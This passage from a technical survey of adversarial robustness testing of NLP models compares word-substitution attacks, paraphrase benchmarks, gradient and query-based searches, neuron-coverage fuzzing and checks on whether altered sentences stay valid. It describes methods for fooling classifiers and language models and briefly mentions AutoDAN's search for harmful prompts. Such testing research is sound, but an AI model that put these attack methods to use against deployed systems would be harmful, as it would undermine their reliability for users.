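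BERT-Attack instead gets its replacement words from a masked language model. Like TextFooler, it ranks the words first, but it hides each word rather than deleting it. It then gives the whole sentence to the language model and takes the most probable words at each position as candidates. One pass produces candidates for the entire text. Because these candidates depend on context, fewer of them should fit only a different sense of the original word.

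A word that fits the context can still be an antonym of the original, because words such as "good" and "bad" occur in much the same contexts. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving the original word visible to the model. If "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well, but leaving it visible keeps the predictions closer to "cat". For sentiment tasks, they also removed antonyms using a synonym dictionary. They acknowledge that some candidates are still antonyms or unrelated words.

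The three methods were compared on BERT classifiers. Accuracy under attack counts a text as correct only if the model classified the original text correctly and the search failed to fool it. In an example from TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, the model classified 157 of 200 reviews correctly, and the search then fooled it on 128 of those 157. The attack's success rate is 128/157, or 81.5%, and the model's accuracy under attack is 29/200, or 14.5%.

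| Data (average words, accuracy before) | Method | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews (157, 95.6%) | BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
| Yelp reviews | TextFooler | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 |
| Yelp reviews | Genetic search | 31.0% | 10.1% | 6,137 |
| IMDB reviews (215, 90.9%) | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| IMDB reviews | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
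| IMDB reviews | Genetic search | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| SNLI, second sentence (8, 89.4%) | BERT-Attack | 7.4% | 12.4% | 16 |
| SNLI, second sentence | TextFooler | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| SNLI, second sentence | Genetic search | 14.7% | 20.8% | 613 |

The genetic search ran on only 50 of the IMDB reviews. The methods also applied different constraints, so the table can't show which search procedure is best. TextAttack's version of BERT-Attack requires an altered text to have a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to the seed, while the threshold for BAE, a similar tool, is about 0.94.

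### Constraints matter more than the search

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, separated the two effects by running the same search methods under the same constraints. For BERT on Yelp reviews, a greedy search that tried every allowed edit in each round succeeded on 39.5% of texts with synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings, 63.2% with synonyms from WordNet and 93.2% with synonyms from HowNet. HowNet is a database that groups words by shared elements of meaning. With the embedding synonyms, all ten search methods succeeded on between 29.9% and 47.2% of texts. The choice of edits and filters made more difference than the choice of search.

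A success rate is weak evidence about a model unless the constraints were good enough to keep the tests valid. Morris and colleagues reran the genetic search with a stricter check of each word's fit in context. The rerun fooled an LSTM on 73% of IMDB reviews and changed 4% of the words, compared with 97% and 14.7% in the original. They had expected the stricter check to lower the success rate. In the TextGrad study, people gave fewer than half of the sentences altered by BAE their original label.

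### Tests written by language models

Word swaps leave the structure of a sentence almost unchanged. A language model can instead rewrite the whole input. For example, it might turn "A baker sells 12 rolls a day. How many does she sell in a week?" into "If a baker's daily sales come to 12 rolls, what is her weekly total?" The tester can also ask for a more formal version, a casual message with typing errors, or the same question inside a longer story. The instruction to the model now defines the allowed edits, and the main constraint is that the answer should still be 84.

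Paraphrased tests have to be checked for changes in meaning. *Brittlebench* (2026) tests GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models on altered versions of existing benchmarks. It used GPT-4o to write the paraphrases, and both GPT-4o and human annotators to judge them. The human check is useful because a model may overlook a shift in meaning that it introduced.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found the same pattern on multiple-choice questions when it repeated the analysis with paraphrases from two other language models. This suggests that the results do not depend on one model's writing style either.

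Paraphrasing a question often changes individual answers without changing the overall score much. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks of factual and mathematical questions. Accuracy usually changed modestly between wordings, but up to about 23% of the answers switched between right and wrong. If 12 answers in 100 go from right to wrong and 11 go the other way, accuracy falls by one percentage point even though 23 answers have changed.

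The failures look much more common when a model has to answer every version correctly. *The Wording Effect* (2026) tested eight models on three benchmarks. On average, the share of problems a model solved under at least one wording was 74.7 percentage points higher than the share it solved under every wording. Two fairly small models with public weights, GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4, solved more than 93% of GSM8K's school-level arithmetic problems in the original wording but less than 40% under every wording.

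These worst-case figures depend on how many paraphrases the tester tries. If a model has an independent 5% chance of failing each paraphrase, it has a 23% chance of failing at least one of five and a 64% chance of failing at least one of twenty. Models that sample their answers can also give different answers to the same wording. A fair control would therefore be to run the original question as many times as there are paraphrases.

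Rewording can also help. Mistral-7B, a small model, went from wrong to right on 37.6% of the problems in a hard mathematics benchmark and from right to wrong on 9.0%. This is partly because a model that starts with few correct answers has few that can become wrong.

*Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that expose factual errors. The paper started with questions that the tested model answered correctly, and counted a wrong answer to a paraphrase as a failure only if a judge considered the paraphrase equivalent to the original question. Stronger models failed less often on a single paraphrase, but still failed on some questions when they had to answer five paraphrases correctly.

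Simple typing errors can reduce a language model's accuracy. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 100 GSM8K problems with step-by-step reasoning. The model's accuracy fell from 90% to 70% when a program swapped letters to create typing errors. The drop is too large to be chance, though with 100 problems its size is uncertain by about ten points either way. OpenAI does not give access to the internals of GPT-4o or GPT-5.4, so the study could use only their outputs.

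*LANTERN* (2026) also found moderate drops from minor typing errors, but much larger drops when it replaced the correct option in a multiple-choice question with "None of these". This edit changes the expected answer in a known way, so the tester can score the response without assuming that the answer stays the same. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

Not every failure is sensitive to wording. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models misuse information they have stored about a user, paraphrased 50 of its test cases to see whether the failures depended on particular phrases. For one kind of misuse, the failure rate went from 36% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a net change of one case, and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro, a net change of four. These totals suggest that wording was not the main cause, but individual cases could again have changed in both directions and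 cancelled out.

### Query cost when only the answer is visible

The number of model calls needed to test with paraphrases is easy to predict. Testing 1,000 questions with five paraphrases each requires 5,000 answers from the model under test, plus the calls needed to write and check the paraphrases. But if none of a question's five paraphrases causes an error, the tester learns little about where to look next.

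TextFooler and BERT-Attack learn from each query because they can see the class probabilities. If a model returns only a label, deleting a word usually leaves the output unchanged, so these methods have no basis for ranking words by importance. *LBA* (2026) treats the label-only case as a search, limited to a fixed number of queries, for a fluent text that is similar to the original but changes the label.

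Recent results with 100 queries per text vary widely. *PivotAttack* (2026) describes a search for groups of words that together hold the model to its answer. The search fooled BERT on only 9.7% of Yelp reviews, changing 1.0% of the words, and most of the competing methods did worse. On Qwen2.5, a language model given the classification task only in its prompt, it succeeded on 93.5% of the Yahoo data set, changing 1.1% of the words. Because the data sets differ, these figures can't rank the models, but they show that 100 queries can be enough to fool one classifier on most texts and rarely enough to fool another.

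### When gradients are worth having

A fair comparison would give both kinds of search the same allowed edits, constraints and amount of computation. The experiments by Yoo and colleagues come closest, although they used the gradient only to decide which words to replace first. They took the length of the gradient at each word as its importance and compared this ranking with TextFooler's deletion ranking and with a random order. In all three cases, the program then tried the substitutes by running the model. These are the success rates for BERT on Yelp, with the average number of queries per successful search in brackets:

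| Source of substitutes | Deletion ranking | Gradient ranking | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 33.7% (189) | 33.2% (55) | 29.9% (61) |
| WordNet | 54.3% (238) | 53.7% (94) | 53.9% (118) |
| HowNet | 91.9% (364) | 77.6% (189) | 72.3% (279) |

With the first two sources, the gradient ranking used less than half as many queries as the deletion ranking and succeeded almost as often. Most of the reduction comes from the ranking step, where deletion needs one query per word and the gradient needs one backward pass. With HowNet, however, the gradient ranking missed many tests that the deletion ranking found. On SNLI with HowNet substitutes, it succeeded on 68.4% of pairs, while a random order succeeded on 82.6%.

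These searches had no query limit. When Yoo and colleagues imposed one, the gradient and random orders did better than deletion at the smallest query budgets, because they could start replacing words immediately. Deletion overtook the random order as the budget grew. Across all the experiments, rankings based on deleting or masking words matched or beat the gradient ranking in most settings.

Using only the length of a gradient is crude because it ignores which substitutes are available. HotFlip and TextGrad account for them. TextGrad also beat a greedy search that used the same candidate words, but TextGrad was allowed restarts, so the budgets were not equal. *Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Waghela, 2024) reports higher success rates for a gradient-guided version of BERT-Attack than for the original. That version was also meant to remove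 BERT-Attack's fixed limit on edits, so the gain may not come from the gradient.

There is less evidence for models that write text. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) identifies perhaps one white-box study of robustness in code generation, a 2023 test of GPT-2 by Zhu and Zhang. Results for BERT and an LSTM are not enough to determine whether gradients would reduce the number of queries needed on a current language model.

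Gradients are most likely to be worth using when the set of allowed edits is large, as in HotFlip's character search or ARCA's search over the whole vocabulary. They may also help with long texts, where ranking words by deletion requires many model runs. For a short sentence with a few acceptable substitutes per word, running the model on every substitute is simpler and gives the true effect of each edit.

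For a closed model, a tester can still use gradients from an open model and try the resulting texts on the closed one. Texts that GBDA generated using GPT-2's gradients, for example, also fooled BERT. But transfer is unreliable. When Jin and colleagues gave two older classifiers the altered IMDB reviews with which TextFooler had fooled BERT, they still labelled 84% and 85% of the reviews correctly.

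## Using neuron coverage to guide text tests

DeepXplore's objective rewards inputs that activate unused neurons, as well as inputs that produce wrong answers. The methods described so far for finding wrong answers on text have no coverage term. Adding one is worth the computation only if inputs that activate new neurons are more likely to expose errors. The evidence for this was already weak on images, where the term slightly reduced the number of differences DeepXplore found on MNIST.

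### RNN-Test's joint objective

*RNN-Test* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to use both parts of the objective on text. It tested *recurrent neural networks* (RNNs), which read a text one token at a time. After each token, every layer computes a list of numbers called the *hidden state*, h, and passes it to the next step. An LSTM keeps a second list, the *cell state* c, which serves as a longer-term memory and helps determine h.

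Because a language model has no wrong class to aim for, RNN-Test tries to make the network's internal states inconsistent with each other. Normally, h_t tends to rise with the previous hidden state h_{t−1} and with c_t. The search rewards the opposite at a randomly chosen step t:

```
obj = Σ_layers (h_{t−1} + c_t − h_t)  +  Σ_k e_k
```

The first sum grows when the previous hidden state and the cell state rise while the current hidden state falls. The second sum is the coverage term, in which each e_k is a state that the tests have not yet covered. The program gives priority to states that are close to being covered, then computes the gradient of the whole objective with respect to the input.

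For speech, RNN-Test adds the gradient directly to the sound wave. For text, it adds the gradient to one token's embedding, multiplying the gradient by 1, 2, 3 and so on until the nearest token is no longer the original. In the earlier invented example, "good" changes to "bad" once the step exceeds 0.4. Increasing the multiplier this way avoids wasting a test on a step that rounds back to the seed, but it doesn't control what the new word means.

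### Coverage of hidden and cell states

Plain neuron coverage was nearly useless for the small language model in these experiments. Guo and colleagues treated the hidden state of each layer at each step as the output of one neuron. The model has two layers and reads ten tokens at a time, so it has only 20 neurons by this count. At most four inputs were needed to activate all of them at a threshold of 0.5. In comparison, all 10,000 MNIST test pictures together activated only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in the digit classifiers that Pei and colleagues tested. When Guo and colleagues used neuron coverage as the only objective for the language model, the search produced no altered texts.

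They proposed two finer measures. *Hidden-state coverage* is based on the individual entries of h. An entry counts as covered once it has been the largest in its list, because the largest entry probably has the most influence on the next word. Each input has only one largest entry per list, so covering a list of 200 entries takes at least 200 inputs. Four sentences therefore can't reach full coverage, and in the experiments coverage stayed very low.

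*Cell-state coverage* applies tanh to each cell state and divides the output range, −1 to 1, into five sections. It records the share of cell states in each section. Most fall near the middle, so the search targets the outer sections.

### Perplexity as a sign of error

The team compared RNN-Test with random edits and with adapted versions of the fast gradient sign method and DLFuzz. They used 25 seed sentences for the language model, 160 misspelled sentences for a spell checker and 20 recordings for a speech recognizer. For the last two, success means that the altered input made the model's output worse:

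| Method | Language model's perplexity | Spell checker, success | Speech recognizer, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 150.46 | | |
| Random edits | 229.97 | 64.58% | 40.67% |
| Fast gradient sign method, adapted | 240.07 | 73.61% | 90.00% |
| DLFuzz, adapted | 233.35 | 73.61% | 67.50% |
| RNN-Test, hidden-state coverage | 285.13 | 73.61% | 100.00% |
| RNN-Test, cell-state coverage | 277.44 | 76.39% | 100.00% |

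RNN-Test raised the language model's perplexity the most, but this doesn't show that the model made more errors. For example, the seed "no it was n't black Monday" had a perplexity of 259.67. RNN-Test replaced "Monday" with a dollar sign, which raised the perplexity to 513.91. The adapted DLFuzz used "due" instead, which raised it to only 357.38. A good language model should assign a low probability to "black $", and failing to do so would be an error. The search with the highest score may simply pick the least plausible words.

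Random replacement already produced about 60% of RNN-Test's largest increase. A tester could check the rest by scoring the altered texts with a second, better language model. If that model also assigned them much lower probabilities than the originals, the tester would learn little from the increase about the model under test. The paper also shows that the model's continuation of the sentence changed from "economy goes forward on behalf of" to "soviets appear reluctant toward nov. a.m", but there is no correct continuation of "black $" to compare it with.

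The spell checker provides better evidence because its correct output is known. In one sentence, it corrected "theocean" to "the ocean". After RNN-Test changed the input to "theoKcean", the output was "the cocean". A reader can still recover the intended words from the changed input, so this is a fair test and a real failure. However, RNN-Test's advantage over the other gradient methods was small, at most three percentage points. Guo and colleagues suggested that the spell checker's sparse embedding space had limited the search. The speech results fit this explanation. Sound doesn't need to be rounded to tokens, and RNN-Test had a much larger advantage on speech, though the test used only 20 recordings.

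### What the coverage term added

The main comparison always ran RNN-Test with one of its coverage terms, so it can't show how much those terms helped. In separate experiments, a search guided only by state coverage raised the language model's perplexity to 237 or 238, barely more than random replacement did. Adding hidden-state coverage to the adapted fast gradient sign method raised perplexity from 240.07 to 256.91, while adding neuron coverage raised it only to 241.23.

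For the spell checker, cell-state coverage on its own had the highest success rate of any method, 77.78%, but adding it to the fast gradient sign method lowered that method's success rate from 73.61% to 70.83%. Across the three models, the correlations between coverage and the damage to performance were weak or negative. The researchers concluded that coverage may help guide a search, but that high coverage is not evidence of a good search.

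They also added altered texts to the language model's training data and reported that its test perplexity fell 12.6%, from 117.53 to 102.75. On separate validation data, it fell only 1.2%. The seeds for this model came from the test data, so the added texts may have included near-copies of some test sentences, which could explain much of the difference.

DeepStellar and testRNN are two other tools for RNNs from the same period. As Guo and colleagues describe them, DeepStellar simplifies the network into a Markov chain, a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, and measures how much of the chain the tests cover. testRNN has coverage measures for LSTMs, some of which track how the states change over time. Both tools change inputs directly, for example by adding random noise, and stop based on coverage.

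testRNN's better method had found 63 adversarial examples in 2,000 tests on an LSTM that classifies MNIST digits, while RNN-Test found 348 in 500. The teams used different copies of the network, and only RNN-Test used gradients. Since the inputs were images, the result mainly confirms that gradients work well on pixels.

### Neurons in a transformer

BERT, GPT-2 and nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which consist of blocks with two parts. The attention part combines information from different tokens, and the feed-forward part processes each token separately. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing coverage criteria on transformers, with detailed results for BERT, T5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

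The neurons they counted were the outputs of both parts of each block, the activations inside the feed-forward part, and the combined outputs of the *attention heads*, which each compute one way of relating the tokens. They left out the queries, keys and values that a head uses to calculate how much each token should draw on the others.

A transformer computes a value for each neuron at every token, and the researchers averaged these values over the whole text. Averaging reduces computation and noise, but it can hide a brief response, which is the kind a one-word edit might cause. Suppose a neuron has the value 4.0 at one unusual word and 0 at the other 19 tokens. Its average is 0.2, which is below a threshold of 0.25, so the neuron does not count as active.

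The criteria differ in what they count. The table also gives the change in each measure when the researchers added altered texts to a set of unaltered ones, averaged over models like GPT-2 and Llama 2, which only generate text from left to right:

| Criterion | What it measures | Change from harmless edits | Change from error-causing edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (NC), threshold 0.75 | Neurons above the threshold | 0.019 | 0.041 |
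| KMNC, 100 sections | Sections of each neuron's training range that the tests reach | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| NBC | Values above or below the training range | 0.216 | 0.221 |
| SNAC | Values above the training range | 0.218 | 0.226 |
| NLC | How neurons in a layer vary together | −0.019 | −0.013 |
| NLC+ | The same, ignoring texts that would lower the measure | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| CC | Causal links between neurons that the tests reveal | 0.001 | 0.006 |

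NLC can fall when tests are added because it measures variation. For example, the values −1 and 1 have a variance of 1, and adding a 0 lowers it to 2/3. NLC+ avoids this by skipping texts that would lower the score, but its result depends on the order of the texts. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews the paper that introduced NLC.

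Low thresholds leave few neurons for new tests to cover in a transformer too. The unaltered texts alone covered 100% of BERT's neurons at a threshold of 0.25, 99.9% at 0.5 and 83.0% at 0.75. Coverage was lower for Llama 2, at 96.6%, 60.3% and 37.1% for the same thresholds. A tester who wants to use neuron coverage therefore has to tune the threshold to each model.

### Harmless edits raise coverage almost as much

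Many earlier studies had shown that adversarial examples raise coverage, but any new input can do that, whether or not the model gets it wrong. To separate the effect of errors from the effect of new input, Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly and made two altered sets of the same size. They used TextFooler and two other tools to make the error-causing set, whose edits changed the model's answer. The harmless set, which served as the control, had similar edits to letters or words that left the answer unchanged.

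In one pair from a data set for judging whether two questions mean the same thing, changing "How" to "Htow" did not change the model's answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" switched it from "not equivalent" to "equivalent".

Error-causing edits raised coverage only slightly more than harmless edits did, so new coverage was not a good sign of error. Averaged over all 33 combinations of criterion, setting and type of model in the paper's table, harmless edits raised the measure by 0.046 and error-causing edits raised it by 0.048. (The abstract gives the difference as 0.32% and the text also gives it as 0.28%, but the table's entries average 0.23 percentage points.) These averages are rough because the criteria have different scales, but the individual rows mostly show the same pattern.

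Error-causing edits probably do raise coverage more than harmless ones, since the difference was significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons for which the paper gives a significance test. But the difference is too small to be much use in practice. If coverage rises after an edit, a tester learns that the input produced neuron activity that earlier inputs had not, but hardly anything about whether the model got it wrong. The largest absolute gap in the table is for plain neuron coverage at the highest threshold, which rose by 0.019 with harmless edits and 0.041 with error-causing ones, but in BERT-like models the same measure rose by 0.024 and 0.026.

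### Coverage-guided fuzzing of text

A weak signal might still be useful if a search can apply it thousands of times. *Fuzzing* tests software by automatically feeding it many randomly altered inputs. Coverage-guided fuzzing keeps the altered inputs that reach new code and alters them again. *TensorFuzz* (2018) applied this idea to neural networks, with activity inside the network in place of code coverage. Its developers reported that they knew of no earlier work that had done so.

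The version for text by Ren and colleagues works as follows:

1. Put 1,000 seed texts in a queue.
2. Take the next text and alter it by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words.
3. Run the model. If its answer has changed, save the new text as a failure.
4. If the answer is the same but coverage has increased, add the new text to the queue so that the program can alter it further.
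5. Stop after 10,000 altered texts.

The program needs the model's internal activations but no gradients. The team used the three criteria that take the least computation:

| Guidance | Failures in 10,000 texts | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None (random edits) | 1,589 | not given |
| NC | 1,604 | 97 |
| NBC | 1,815 | 115 |
| SNAC | 1,801 | 157 |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 |

Plain neuron coverage added only 15 failures, which could easily be chance. All three criteria together added 456, an increase of 4.56 percentage points, or 29%. (The paper's introduction gives 3.35%.)

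Without a running time for random mutation, it is hard to say whether the extra failures justify the time spent tracking coverage. At its own success rate, random mutation would need about 12,900 texts to find 2,045 failures. If tracking coverage makes each test more than 29% slower, a tester would find failures faster by running more random tests without it. The run with all three criteria took 2.7 times as long as the one with neuron coverage alone. If these are total running times, the tracking takes far more time than it saves. For translation and summarization, the guided runs took between 36 minutes and just over two hours.

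It is also unclear how many of the extra failures are valid. The researchers excluded word swaps because these can change the meaning, as when "I saw a man with a telescope" becomes "I saw a telescope with a man". But they don't report having people check, or even using a similarity score to check, that the remaining edits preserved the meaning. Changing a tense, for example, can reverse the answer to a question about when something happened.

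As the paper describes it, the random baseline alters only the original seeds, while the guided program can alter the same text several times. Repeated edits are more likely to change the correct answer. If each edit had a 5% chance of doing so, three edits would change it about 14% of the time. Repeated edits also give the model more chances to make a real mistake. The guided search could therefore find more failures even if coverage provided no useful guidance.

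For translation and summarization, the researchers measured the fall in BLEU, which scores how closely the output's wording matches a reference text. Random edits lowered it by 7.11%, and edits guided by all three criteria lowered it by 10.65%. But if an edit changes the source sentence's meaning, even a correct translation will match the old reference less closely. The researchers describe the guided edits as "more semantically disruptive", which could mean that they exposed more errors or that they changed the meaning of more source sentences.

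### LeCov

Xie, Song and colleagues (2024) used a better control in *LeCov*. They had already applied coverage-guided fuzzing to Llama 2 and the chat model Vicuna, using nine criteria of their own. Four describe the outputs of attention heads, three count neurons and two measure uncertainty in the model's next-token predictions. A neuron counts as active if its activation exceeds the threshold at any step of text generation, so a brief activation still counts even if an average over all steps would hide it.

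The random control also puts altered texts back in the queue, but chooses at random which ones to keep. Both searches therefore edit texts repeatedly, which isolates the effect of coverage much better. For Llama 2 on a set of factual questions, 60% of the control's tests produced failures, compared with 86% when the simplest neuron criterion guided the search. Two versions of AutoDAN, a genetic search for harmful prompts, reached 66% and 70%. The neuron criterion had the highest failure rate in six of eight combinations of model and data set.

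This is the strongest evidence in favour of coverage guidance for language models, but the failures need a closer look. The edits include deleting random words and swapping two words, which can easily turn a question into a different one. An automatic judge then decided whether the answer was truthful. The paper doesn't describe limiting the seeds to questions the model had answered correctly, so some failures may have been there before any edit. The random control has the same problem, but coverage guidance may favour stranger texts, and the judge may be less reliable on those.

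Coverage under the best-performing criterion was also close to its maximum. In another experiment on Llama 2, 1,000 tests made from questions in a single category covered 91% of neurons by this measure, and tests from all categories covered 99.6%. Once nearly every neuron counts as covered, the measure gives the program little basis for choosing one new text over another. It would be useful to know whether the criterion's advantage came early in the run, when more neurons were still uncovered.

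Ren and colleagues call their work the first to explore how well traditional neuron coverage criteria work on transformer language models. The claim holds only if "traditional" is read strictly, because two earlier papers had introduced new coverage criteria for such models. *LeCov* came out two years earlier and shares two authors with the 2026 study, Jiayang Song and Lei Ma. *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, by Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022), measured coverage of the attention layers in transformers. The 2026 study mainly compares older criteria and cites neither paper.

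### Errors or diversity?

Researchers had already disputed the value of neuron coverage for testing image classifiers. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) added a coverage term to existing gradient attacks, much as DeepXplore does. Higher coverage generally came with fewer errors found, less natural pictures and wrong answers concentrated in fewer classes, although they had expected better tests.

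*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation. Adversarial examples exist almost everywhere in the space that coverage criteria divide up, so a search for errors will find them whether or not it also raises coverage. The earlier successes of coverage-guided testing would then be due to the search for errors. This fits DeepXplore's own results and an experiment in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), where a coverage-driven tool was less effective than an ordinary gradient attack. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states a similar finding in its title.

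Defenders of coverage can reply that a test set should be varied as well as likely to cause failures, and that coverage measures variety. The 2026 study by Ren and colleagues supports this claim about variety. They compared a set of 5,000 different texts with sets made by repeatedly altering a small part of it. A measure of diversity should give the original set the highest value, a large set of near-copies a lower one and a smaller set of near-copies the lowest. In the paper's tables, coverage produced this order in 44 of 55 cases. NBC on BERT, for example, fell from 0.496 to 0.422 and then 0.323. Most of the exceptions involved NLC, NLC+ or low thresholds.

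In another experiment, coverage rose more in 30 of 33 cases when the researchers added 2,500 texts from a new class than when they added 2,500 from the class already present. A tester with labelled texts could just count the classes, so coverage is most useful when labels are missing. Both experiments compared test sets that differed greatly in variety, so they don't show that coverage can rank two ordinary test sets that differ only a little.

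Diversity is useful when a tester has more texts than people can check. Sekhon and colleagues used their coverage measure to shrink test suites from CheckList, a tool that tests language models for specific behaviours. They removed more than 60% of the tests on average while keeping ones that models failed. Coverage can help choose among existing tests in this way without having to distinguish damaging edits from harmless ones.

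Better criteria may need to count something other than neurons. Ren and colleagues suggest including the queries, keys and values, which they left out. Another option is to count *features* like those Cardoso and colleagues searched for. A developer can often tell what pattern a feature responds to, and so could see which patterns the tests had missed. A feature-based criterion would need the same control as neuron coverage, because a harmless typing error can activate new features too.

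## Checking that generated sentences are valid

When a search over text reports that a model's answer has changed, the tester still has to check the sentence. It should be natural and grammatical, it should mean the same as the seed, and the seed's label should still be correct. These are three separate questions, and an edit can pass on one and fail on another. The table adapts examples from Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, and Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*:

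| Edit | Task | Natural | Same meaning | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Great character interaction" → "Gargantuan character interaction" | Positive or negative | no | roughly | yes |
| "a frustrating patchwork" → "a sparkling patchwork" | Positive or negative | yes | no | no |
| "I watched the movie at home, it was nice" → "at the cinema" | Positive or negative | yes | no | yes |
| "Why?" → "Wherefore?" | Modern or early modern English | yes | yes | no |

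A tester mainly needs to know whether an edit preserves the correct label, because that determines whether a reported failure is real. Meaning matters mostly because an edit that preserves it nearly always preserves the label too, and a program can try to compare meanings without knowing the task. But requiring the same meaning is often too strict. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes an edit that replaced "Wednesday" with "Thursday", which changes a fact but would not change the topic of a news report.

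The same edit can also be valid for one task and invalid for another. Moving the film from home to the cinema doesn't change the sentiment. But if the task is to compare the sentence with "I went out for the movie", the correct label changes from contradiction to entailment.

### What the automatic checks miss

The simplest check is to limit the number of edits, but changing one word can be enough to change a sentence's correct label. When TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just" in "always watchable yet hardly memorable", the classifier's prediction changed from negative to positive, and a reader might well agree with the new prediction.

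Many tools also require the old and new words to have similar embeddings, but words with different meanings can have similar embeddings too. Huang and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.846 between "reject" and "accept" and 0.978 between "Tom" and "Jack" in BERT's embeddings. Embeddings adjusted to separate antonyms help with the first pair, but they still give each word a single vector for all its senses. "Charged" and "indicted" mean nearly the same thing in court, so a check that compares only the two words would let "indicted" replace "charged" in a question about an iPhone that is "100% charged".

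Sentence encoders take context into account, but the unchanged words, which make up most of the sentence, can hide the edit. If a measure averages the similarity of 20 words, and 19 are identical while one has a similarity of only 0.2, the average is still 0.96. BERTScore, which matches each word with its most similar counterpart, can also match the wrong words. If an edit changes "I do like the movie, though I did not watch it" to "I do not like the movie, though I did not watch it", BERTScore can match the new "not" with the one that was already there.

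Perplexity and grammar checkers test only whether the text is natural, so "a sparkling patchwork" would probably pass both. Perplexity also penalizes correct but unusual wording. Grammar checkers are good at catching certain errors that word swaps often cause. Morris and colleagues ran LanguageTool, an open-source checker, on 3,115 texts altered by TextFooler or the genetic search. It found 294 cases of "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", compared with 20 in the original texts. But grammar checkers would probably miss a phrase like "Gargantuan character interaction", which breaks no rule of grammar.

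### AEON

Huang and colleagues designed AEON to give the changed words more weight. It computes two scores for each altered text:

1. Compare the altered text with the seed and find the tokens that differ.
2. Around each change, take a patch of five tokens, with the changed one in the middle. Compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings of this patch in the two texts, using a language model whose embeddings depend on context.
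3. Combine the lowest patch similarity, the average patch similarity and the similarity of the whole texts into a meaning score.
4. Hide each token of the altered text in turn and record the probability p that BERT gives it. Combine the lowest and the average probability into a naturalness score.

```
meaning     = 0.1 · min(patch) + 0.2 · avg(patch) + 0.7 · whole text
naturalness = 0.6 · min(p) + 0.4 · avg(p)
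```

For example, suppose a text has a whole-text similarity of 0.95 and one edit with a patch similarity of 0.5. Its meaning score is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.815. AEON requires at least 0.87 for sentiment analysis, 0.90 for judging whether one sentence implies another, and 0.91 for judging whether two questions are equivalent. It therefore rejects this text for all three tasks, although the whole-text similarity alone would have passed.

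In one of the paper's examples, a testing tool changed "The result is a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking" by replacing "powerful" with "terrible". The classifier then labeled the sentence negative, which is correct. AEON rejects the edit because its meaning score is 0.58, well below the threshold of 0.87. The new sentence is good English and rightly passes the naturalness check, but its score of 0.22 is only just above the threshold of 0.21, which shows how strict the check is. If a text contains one word to which BERT assigns a probability near zero, the average probability has to be at least 0.21/0.4 = 0.525 for the text to pass, so a rare name could cause a good sentence to fail.

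To compare AEON with human judgement, Huang and colleagues used four testing tools to generate 8,000 tests for five BERT classifiers. The classifiers apparently failed 3,262 of them. The researchers drew 100 of these failures from each of the five data sets. For each failure, three people rated from 1 to 5 how similar the original and new texts were in meaning and how natural the new text was. They also did the classification task themselves.

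According to the majority's labels, 44% of the failures were false alarms. People judged 71% of the texts to have changed in meaning and 57% to be unnatural, and only 15% were good on both counts. At least 27% of the texts must have changed in meaning but kept their label, since 71% changed in meaning and only 44% changed label. If the sample is representative, about 1,830 of the 3,262 failures were real. (The paper gives 1,435, but that is 44% of 3,262, the share of false alarms.)

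AEON's meaning score agrees only moderately with these judgements. Its average AUC is 0.74, which means it scores a text that kept its meaning above one that did not about three times in four, compared with half the time by chance. On pairs of questions, its AUC is only 0.63, while a neuron-coverage measure reaches 0.76. AEON's naturalness score is weaker, with an average AUC of 0.63.

Filtering with both scores reduced the share of false alarms from 44% to 26.2%. The 26.2% figure may be too low, because the researchers don't say whether they set the thresholds on separate data. They report the quality of the tests that passed, but not how many good tests the filter rejected.

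Filtering also made the generated tests better training data. The team retrained a BERT classifier of film reviews, adding either the tests that AEON ranked highest or the same number of randomly chosen tests to its data. The classifier was more accurate and harder to fool when trained with the highest-ranked tests.

### Constraints that match human judgement

Morris and colleagues asked what happens to a search when its constraints accept only edits that people consider harmless. They began with TextFooler and the genetic search by Alzantot and colleagues. For each tool and data set, they took 100 altered texts and showed each one next to its seed to ten crowd workers, who rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 to 5.

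TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic search's averaged 2.70, both below 4, the score for "agree". The wording of the question affects ratings, because people asked only whether two texts are "similar" tend to give high ratings to texts that share most of their words, even if the meaning is different. On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the same answer.

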